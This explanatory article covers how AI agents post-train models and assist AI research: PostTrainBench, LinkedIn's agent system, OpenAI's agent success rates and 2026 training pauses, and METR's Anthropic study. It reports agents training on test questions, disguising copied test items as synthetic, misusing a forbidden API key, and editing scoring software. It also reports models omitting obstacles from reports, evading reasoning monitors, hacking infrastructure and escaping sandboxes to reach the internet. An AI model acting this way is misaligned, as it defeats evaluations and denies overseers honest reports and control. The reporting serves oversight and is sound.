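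A frontier developer can't put its largest runs through this loop. Llama 3's pretraining used about 21 million GPU-hours in the 54 days over which Meta counted interruptions. A GPT-2-quality run with the agent's first improvements takes 14.4 GPU-hours, so about 1.5 million such runs would fit in that total. Training on that scale also needs recovery software and technicians. A program can still compute the loss, but a low loss doesn't show that a model is ready for release. Passing standard tests doesn't show this either, since GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed them.

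Karpathy suggests that agents search on small models and try the most promising ideas on progressively larger ones. Confirming the results is then the slow part. Even for nanochat, the five runs on the 24-layer model took nine hours of training time, enough for 108 five-minute trials. Some faults also appear only in large models, like the design errors that Microsoft's engineers encountered.

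## Agents that post-train other models

The agent in Karpathy's autoresearch improves a training script and throws away every model it trains. Post-training is a bigger job because the agent must deliver a finished model and usually find the training data. PostTrainBench, a public test released in March 2026, measures how well agents can post-train models on their own.

### How PostTrainBench works

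*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gives an agent a small base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one named test and submit a checkpoint. The agent gets no starter code, data, training settings or human help. The benchmark has 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with seven tests.

The agent may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. A language model reviews the code and data of each run, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

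In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It first confirmed that the base model solved none of 20 sample problems. It then found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that appeared in the test, and started training a LoRA adapter on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, with 38 per cent of its steps completed. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed a run, and added a missing configuration file that the model needed in order to load. The model then solved 28.7 per cent of 150 problems, and after a final run on 30,000 examples it solved 37.3 per cent. The attempt took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 for the agent, plus up to about $30 for the GPU.

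To combine the seven tests into one score, Rank and colleagues weight each test by

w = 1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

and scale the weights so that they add up to 1. The official model is the version that the developer itself post-trained. The difference is 27.5 points on the AIME mathematics competition and 83.5 points on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, so a point gained on AIME counts three times as much as one gained on BFCL.

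### Results and the comparison with developers' models

Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had the best score in March. The table gives averages over the four base models, in per cent:

| Test | Base model | Base model with worked examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
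| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent's result looks less impressive next to the third column of the table. Base models often fail because they write answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to raise the average to 18.1 per cent without training. Opus 4.6 beat that by about five points, nearly all of which came from function calling. On four of the other six tests, the untrained model with examples did slightly or clearly better than the model Opus 4.6 trained.

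Agents beat the official models on a few individual tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67. Agents also reached 91 per cent with SmolLM3-3B on the same test, where the official model scored 84, and 33 per cent with Gemma on GPQA, where it scored 31. The agents had an advantage because they could sacrifice other abilities to raise one score, whereas Google had to produce a model that could chat, write code, follow safety rules and handle many languages. But the agents had only ten GPU-hours, while official post-training typically takes thousands.

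Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence. That description fits the agent, which has to handle 28 different tasks, but no agent has to produce a single model that does well on all seven tests.

The scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, reports newer results, but only for Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software reached 36.5 per cent and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reached 30.8, compared with 4.5 for the base model and 44.8 for the official one. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79 per cent of the gap between the base and official models. Opus 4.6 had closed 36 per cent in March, but that figure averages four base models, so the comparison is rough. The model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained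 came within eight points of the official one in school mathematics, science and health advice, and beat it in function calling. Its weakest area by far was creative writing, where it scored 13.6 per cent against the official model's 49.2.

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 per cent in Codex but 7.7 per cent in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Many agents stopped after two or three hours, which limited the benefit of extra time. Rank and colleagues tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often finished well before the tenth hour.

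All these models are small. In A-Evolve-Training, a similar project, an agent system reportedly took a 30-billion-parameter model through four rounds of training.

### Training on the test

In the larger March evaluation, the reviewing model flagged 23 cases in which an agent had trained on test material or used a forbidden model. Five agents were responsible:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times in the training data. A comment in its code said that the purpose was to overfit to the test.
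- Opus 4.6 copied test problems into data that it labelled as synthetic. In one case it added a suffix to the function names and left the rest of each problem unchanged.
- Kimi K2.5 failed repeatedly to train Qwen3-1.7B and submitted the official version of the model instead.

In an earlier run, an agent broke a rule it had already acknowledged. Some tasks include a key to OpenAI's API for grading answers, and the instructions forbid using it for anything else. About two and a half hours into a creative-writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction and switched to public data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it used the key to generate training examples. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window by then.

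Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs), which Rank and colleagues take as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results support this only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6 per cent, and no flags.

The cheating also casts some doubt on the best-known win over an official model, the 89 per cent that GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved with Gemma on BFCL. The portion of the public BFCL data labelled "train" contains the test questions, and the agent trained on it in runs with three of the four base models. Flagged runs receive the base model's score, so the 89 per cent presumably comes from a run that passed the review, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing model can miss violations.

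Newer models have not solved the problem. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as the agent for their experiments in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, but went back to Opus 4.6. The newer models either gave very uneven results or contaminated their training data with test questions.

### Carrying out a plan and changing it

To find out why agents stop improving, Lim and colleagues analysed the records of 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench by 20 combinations of model and software. The average attempt included 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations. In one attempt, Claude Code trained four successive versions of a model and raised its GSM8K score from 0.10 to 0.65 in the first four hours.

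Lim and colleagues conclude that agents complete the training pipeline reliably, but they could verify that training started in only 900 of the attempts. The other 438, about a third, count as zero in the average, which obscures how many attempts failed. The attempts that did train averaged 5.7 runs each. "Reliable" is therefore a fair description of agents once training is under way, but it overstates how well the whole set did, which includes weak models as well as strong ones.

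The analysis separates two kinds of decision. A strategy consists of the training algorithm (such as supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning), the source of the data, and the order of the training stages. Execution covers everything else, including the learning rate, the format of the data and the repair of bugs. For an agent that never leaves its first strategy, the distance from the best possible score splits into two parts:

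total gap = (best score of any strategy − best score of the first strategy) + (best score of the first strategy − score reached)

If the best strategy could reach 80 per cent and supervised fine-tuning at most 65, an agent that has reached 60 with fine-tuning can gain 5 points through better execution. The remaining 15 points require a different strategy. In practice, nobody knows the two maximum scores (80 and 65 here), so the formula clarifies the argument but can't be used to measure the two parts of the gap.

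Agents rarely changed strategy. Of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, 74 (2.1 per cent) differed in algorithm, data source or stages. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because Lim and colleagues could trace the data source in only 1,801 of the 4,344 runs to which this applied. The method tried first depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code started by fine-tuning all the weights in 72 per cent of the attempts where they could identify the choice, and Codex started with adapters in 90 per cent.

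Rarely changing strategy would make sense if the first strategy were usually the best. To test whether it is, Lim and colleagues ran further experiments with Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME, giving the agent ten hours on four GPUs.

They first gave the agent more experience to draw on: a journal of its experiments, a library of advice distilled from 908 documents about training software, and a second agent that examined checkpoints and suggested improvements. The average score rose from 33.3 to 48.6 per cent, compared with 62.8 for the official model. The second agent contributed most. The main agent followed all 22 of its suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the scripts for it but never ran them, and instead trained 14 variants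 of supervised fine-tuning. These counts come from one run per test and count repeated advice each time, so they show only three separate cases of an agent ignoring advice, including one in which it did so many times.

Giving the agent more compute for its own reasoning did not help it change course either. On GSM8K, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens it used. On AIME, about 14 million more tokens led to one more correct answer out of 30, which could be chance.

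Human intervention made a difference. When a person reviewed the plan for AIME before training and asked for reinforcement learning, the agent carried it out competently and dropped a preparatory stage it found unnecessary. It then stuck to the new strategy as firmly as it had stuck to its own. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues restarted a run from a point saved partway through and told the agent to switch to a strategy they named. With the same remaining time, it did better on all three tests than when left alone, by up to 17.44 points on GSM8K.

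Lim and colleagues conclude that agents can tell when their strategy has stalled and have the skill to carry out another, but don't decide to reconsider it. The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers used one run per test and chose both when to switch and what to try next, so the gain partly reflects a person's judgement. Records of other attempts show that switching can also do harm. One agent that moved from supervised fine-tuning to training on preferred and rejected answers raised a writing score from about 8 to 16.7 per cent, but another agent's score fell from 0.539 to 0.478 after the same move.

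The paper proposes having the agent explicitly choose, after every evaluation, whether to continue or switch. One of its own experiments suggests that this will not be enough. When asked at the same saved points to reconsider its strategy, without being given an alternative, the agent decided to carry on every time. The paper's second proposal, to run both branches from many saved points and train agents on which one turned out better, looks more promising.

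Other groups already train agents to post-train models or give them a more structured procedure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of these systems. DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative ways to prepare data, so an agent can return to an earlier branch. AutoTrainess divides the job into fixed steps for planning, data, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates many runnable post-training tasks, and a model can then learn from recorded attempts at them.

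### Agents in LinkedIn's production system

At a company, an agent that trains models has to work with existing software, and somebody has to be accountable for the result. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang et al., 2026) describes a system that LinkedIn has used since May 2026. The system mainly trains models that rank and recommend content, which are much smaller and faster to train than the large language models in most of the earlier cases.

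The system has two parts. AutoTorch writes new models or converts old ones to PyTorch. AutoResearch, which is unrelated to Karpathy's program of the same name, then looks for improvements.

AutoTorch first builds a model on one GPU with a sample of the data. Fixed programs check that the code works with LinkedIn's platform and that the loss falls in a trial of 30 training steps. If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again, typically about four times. An engineer then reviews the code, and the agent starts full training on several GPUs only after the engineer approves it.

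Of 115 runs, 92 finished full training, and 77 of those (two-thirds of all runs) produced a model that met the quality requirements. LinkedIn's teams estimate that converting a model now takes about two weeks of elapsed time instead of eight. Ray and colleagues do not measure how many hours of engineers' work this saves.

| Stage | Median time |
|---|---|
| Writing and repairing the model on sample data | 6.3 hours |
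| One successful full training job | 33 minutes |
| From the start to an exported model, including engineers' review | 2.4 days |

The times come from different sets of runs and do not add up exactly, but full training is clearly a small part of the total. Faster GPUs would therefore barely shorten this cycle. Ray and colleagues do not say how much of the 2.4 days a finished draft spent waiting for an engineer.

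AutoResearch usually runs four experiments at once and keeps the best one if it beats the current model. A program outside the agent records the results, chooses the winner and enforces the time limit, so the agent cannot lose track of its experiments or declare success by itself. At the end, the system compares the chosen model with the original on data not used in the search, to guard against mistaking a lucky score for a real improvement. By this measure, 28 of 100 models improved. But Ray and colleagues mention no minimum gain, and a change with no real effect would still beat the original about half the time, so some of the 28 improvements may be due to chance.

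Experiments also fail because of faults in the training environment, in software the code depends on, or in the agent's own tooling. The agent then reads the error logs, looks for the cause and writes a repair. It can't change the tooling directly, so it submits a pull request, a proposed edit that engineers review and automated tests check before it becomes part of the shared code. The system also stores successful repairs so that later runs don't have to diagnose the same fault again. Ray and colleagues do not report how many repairs engineers accepted or how long the repairs took.

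People therefore keep control at several points:

- An engineer approves each new model's code before full training, and has to give explicit approval for a converted model that scores below 90 out of 100 for its similarity to the original.
- Engineers review changes to the tooling.
- An engineer approves any deployment.
- If the agent needs help, the system alerts the responsible team by chat and pauses the task, releasing its GPUs in the meantime.

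A mistaken repair to shared tooling could affect every later run and the checks meant to catch mistakes. Agents in early PostTrainBench trials edited the scoring software to raise their results, which is a good reason for a person to review changes to shared tooling even when an agent can write them unaided.

### Fixing a known fault and answering an open question

Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about whether agents have the judgement for research. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making models behave as intended, mitigated all ten failures they were assigned. In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents carried out two projects on questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original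 authors rejected both results.

People had already supplied more of the judgement in the Anthropic work than in the other study. They had identified a failure to fix, and an agent could judge an attempted remedy by whether the failure became less common. The agents in the other study started from a question. They had to decide which experiments would answer it, interpret the results, and convince researchers who knew the subject well. A program can't easily check any of that, so the agents had no score they could use to tell when they were going wrong.

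Lim and colleagues found a similar difference on a smaller scale, where agents improved steadily at whatever they were already doing and did best when a person told them to do something else. Two open-ended studies are too few to show how often agents would fail at such work. But Anthropic's result suggests that developers could hand a good deal of post-training to agents without waiting for better research judgement, as long as people can name the fault and measure it.

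## Who launches and watches training runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers now give agents much of the daily work of training models, from writing experiment code to watching runs and tracing faults. The company has published two sets of internal measurements on how well this works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 6 September and covers the year up to mid-August. A sequel in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, extends the figures to October. It estimates how often agents complete a task on their own:

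| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers rely heavily on agents despite these failure rates. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account. Nobody can follow 16 agents closely, so it matters how often they succeed without help.

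### How OpenAI grades the agents

The success rates are based on researchers' real requests rather than a fixed test. For the September figures, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews other agents' sessions and judges how they ended. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could establish, and grouped them by how long a person would probably take. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so joining the two series into one trend would be misleading.

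In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. For example, if agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks and people intervene in 35 of those 60, the agents complete only 25 on their own. The November figures are more useful for judging how far a training cycle could run unattended, because they concern success without help.

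An AI grader can miss the same mistakes as the agent it grades. This is a risk here because TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. Leaving out unclear cases adds uncertainty. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 per cent.

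OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes. If agents succeed at 70 per cent of one kind of task and 10 per cent of another, and researchers delegate equal numbers of both, the average is 40 per cent. If researchers learn to make three-quarters of their requests the easier kind, the average rises to 55 per cent with the same model. The average can also fall, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. Still, scores on PostTrainBench, where the tasks stay the same, also rose quickly over the year, so better models probably account for a good part of the increase.

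### Why watching a run is easier than starting one

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The first, third and last figures below come from OpenAI's own summary and the other two from the Russian account:

| Work | Agents' success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
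| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a trained model and delivers its answers. Reinforcement learning also needs inference code, to produce the model's attempts.

TechRadar also gives rates for broader groups of tasks between August and October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Agents do better at reading and explaining than at building something that works. This fits the weaknesses TechRadar lists, which include software quality, experiment planning and research judgement.

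Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. An agent that monitors a run reads the loss curve and the logs, compares them with what it expected and reports the result. If it misreads a graph, it can look again a few minutes later. An agent that launches a run has to get the data, starting checkpoint, settings and machine allocation all right, and one mistake can stop the job or waste days of computing. Serving code must be correct and run fast on many GPUs. Some of these tasks may also take longer, which would lower their success rates even if they were no harder per hour.

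Monitoring can also look easier than it is because most checks find nothing wrong. If a run has a fault at 5 of 100 checks, an agent that always reports a healthy run is right 95 times and misses every fault. The 79 per cent figure doesn't measure how many real problems the agents caught. That number matters more for an unattended run, since one missed fault could spoil the checkpoint that everyone later builds on.

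The evidence that agents help with troubleshooting is better. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took up the questions. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI grader, but it doesn't show whether the agents' answers were always right.

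### What happens when the steps form a chain

A training cycle needs many tasks to go well, so its chance of finishing without help is lower than that of a typical single task. As a simple example, suppose one cycle consists of launching a run, monitoring it and writing one piece of serving code, and that success at one task does not affect the others. The chance that agents finish all three alone is

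0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25 = 0.069

or about 7 per cent. People would have to help in the other 93 of 100 cycles.

Real cycles don't follow this formula, partly because the number of tasks varies. A frontier run involves far more than three, while a small one may reuse existing serving code, which would make the figure about 28 per cent. Successes are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a new model when it launches the run may also write bad serving code for it. The true figure could range from zero, if the failures fell on different cycles, to 25 per cent, the rate for the hardest task, if the same cycles tended to go well at every step.

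Agents can also try again, and with two independent attempts at each task, their chances of success rise to 58 per cent for launching, 96 per cent for monitoring and 44 per cent for serving code. The whole chain then succeeds about 24 per cent of the time. But a second attempt happens only if someone or something notices that the first one failed, and code that works but slightly distorts the model's output is harder to notice than a run that crashes.

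The example still shows where improvement would matter. Perfect monitoring would raise the result only from 7 to 9 per cent, while doubling the success rate for serving code would raise it to 14 per cent. Automating the tasks agents already do well therefore brings a developer only a little closer to an unattended cycle. OpenAI similarly expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

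### The research intern and the 16-minute task

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

This claim holds only because the definition is so loose. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so October's success rate of 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours doesn't contradict the claim, and "under human direction" allows people to correct the agent along the way. An intern who finished one in three day-long assignments alone would need a lot of supervision, but could still complete a project lasting several days with help.

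OpenAI's researchers are delegating a wider range of work to agents. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they produced more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

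Using the same data, Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI can succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks up to about 16 minutes long. He adjusted this figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Data that Google published with its Gemini Argon model give a figure of about nine minutes.

These lengths are far shorter than those people extrapolate from tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities. Naam calculates that such estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI, which would put the estimates at nearly nine hours. He acknowledges that part of the gap arises because METR times programmers who are generally skilled but new to the problem, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. He attributes the remaining factor of at least three to the messiness of real work. Tests need tasks with a clear right answer,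 while a researcher's request may be vague and depend on half-documented software.

A 16-minute limit and a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours can both be right, but only if length is a poor guide to difficulty. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its success rate on a task of t minutes would be

success = 0.8^(t/16)

At three hours, this gives about 8 per cent. OpenAI's agents did far better on long tasks, so they must fail at many short tasks for reasons other than length, such as the kind of work or missing information. So cutting a long job into short pieces would not make it reliable.

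Naam also finds that the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the forecast scenario *AI 2027* would predict. This is a fair warning against treating test results as forecasts of unattended work, but his measure has the same weakness as OpenAI's. If researchers gave better agents trickier problems that take the same time, the agents could improve a good deal before the figure rose. The 80 per cent threshold matters for a process that nobody checks, but a researcher who can quickly review four drafts and keep the good one may gain a lot from agents that fail half the time.

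### Who supplies the ideas

OpenAI's staff consider that gain large. In a poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

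The same researchers gave people nearly all the credit for the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

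One of the pretraining researchers had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone runs it at a larger scale. These accounts are a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to say afterwards who had an idea, but they are consistent with the finding that planning makes up a small share of the agents' output.

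OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. The rating appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document dated 17 November, and thezvi quotes the relevant passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company. The wording does not rule out earlier internal models that reached High but were not released. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with Astra, falls below the threshold.

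OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the two levels in general terms. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that has one. A Critical capability could create new routes to such harm. A High rating therefore means that AI-assisted research has become a serious enough risk to need safeguards. It doesn't imply that Astra can train its successor alone, and the success rates from the same month suggest that it can't.

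According to the passages of the card that thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If an agent launches a training run and omits a problem from its report, the run is harder for a person or another agent to monitor. The omission could also mislead a grader that relies on the agent's account and inflate the success rate.

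### The training pauses of 2026

People at OpenAI also decide whether training continues at all. They stopped or restricted it three times between July and September, each time because of what the models had done or might be able to do:

| Start | Cause | What OpenAI stopped or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure | A service used for training; then reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
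| 7 August | Early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Astra could run only in higher-security research environments |
| 20 September | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days |

The July case came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI shut down the service that runs containers, the isolated workspaces where models carry out tasks during training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Researchers had to rebuild their workflows, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Some reinforcement learning of Astra-class models continued, but most of it up to 6 August was done to test the new security measures. Anthropic also paused some of its reinforcement learning that summer.

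The August restrictions show that limiting one model may do little to slow a laboratory as a whole. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the GPU capacity allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after the restrictions took effect. Researchers found other uses for the GPUs, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that other models had been using about three times as much capacity as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

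When OpenAI published these figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Two weeks later the company had to stop training again. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is probably a misprint for 20 September, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said the pause lasted 11 days.

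To find out whether training could safely resume, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways to do so. They escaped their isolated workspaces, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. One of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI patched the weaknesses, blocked internet access for the training of its most advanced models and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

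The September pause is therefore over, although OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

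The two full pauses lasted about 25 days, roughly a third of the time between 20 July and 1 October. Meta's Llama 3 run lost less than a tenth of its 54 days, or under five and a half days, to machine failures and all other interruptions. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI paused only part of its training and could use the GPUs for other work. But security problems delayed OpenAI's most advanced models that summer for longer than hardware failures delayed Llama 3, and better recovery software would not have shortened the pauses.

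## How much faster Anthropic's models improve: METR's investigation

The success rates of OpenAI's agents do not show whether the agents help the company improve its models faster. METR, an outside group, investigated this question at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from Anthropic's use of AI.

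### What METR had access to

METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs and included some fifteen interviews. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of the data that Anthropic shared. It includes:

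- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- the computing power used for training;
- gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- headcount, and which staff contributed to which advances;
- code changes, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys.

Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a few cases. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

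Three of those models were new, and METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, so METR could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, whereas a timeline of public launches alone would date Anthropic's progress too late.

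METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question.

### What "twice as fast" measures

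The main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's scores on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. An index of this type estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. It chooses them so that the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the models' real results. The constant k sets how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests, which they need to do because new models soon get nearly everything right on the old ones.

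METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = slope after October 2025 / slope before October 2025

The recent slope was 1.9 times the earlier one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a LessWrong user replotted the graph, gives the recent slope as 29 points a year. The earlier slope must then have been about 15, so Anthropic gained in one year what would previously have taken almost two. This ratio doesn't directly measure how long a training cycle lasts. The scores could rise twice as fast because Anthropic finishes models more often or because each new model is a bigger advance.

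The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that the index has no natural unit. What a ten-point rise means depends entirely on the estimated difficulty of the tests, so if the index places the hardest tests too far apart, recent progress looks faster than it was. Brinsa reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

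METR's other choices affected the result less. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that METR also varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the set of models, and that almost every version still gave a figure of around two.

METR's overall estimate is a judgement based partly on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two, but METR writes that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. A factor of 1.3 would mean Anthropic made about 16 months of progress in the past year, and a factor of 3 would mean it made three years of progress.

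### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, each year now brings one extra year of progress at the old rate, and AI use accounts for 0.8 years of that. In that case, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

Computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, since larger training runs usually produce better models. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but METR is confident that this growth has not sped up enough to explain the change. According to Rodriguez, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

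The timing is also some evidence, though weak, that AI caused the faster improvement. The slope changed in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time, but METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The claim that AI is now the main cause therefore depends mostly on what has happened since.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Employees had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

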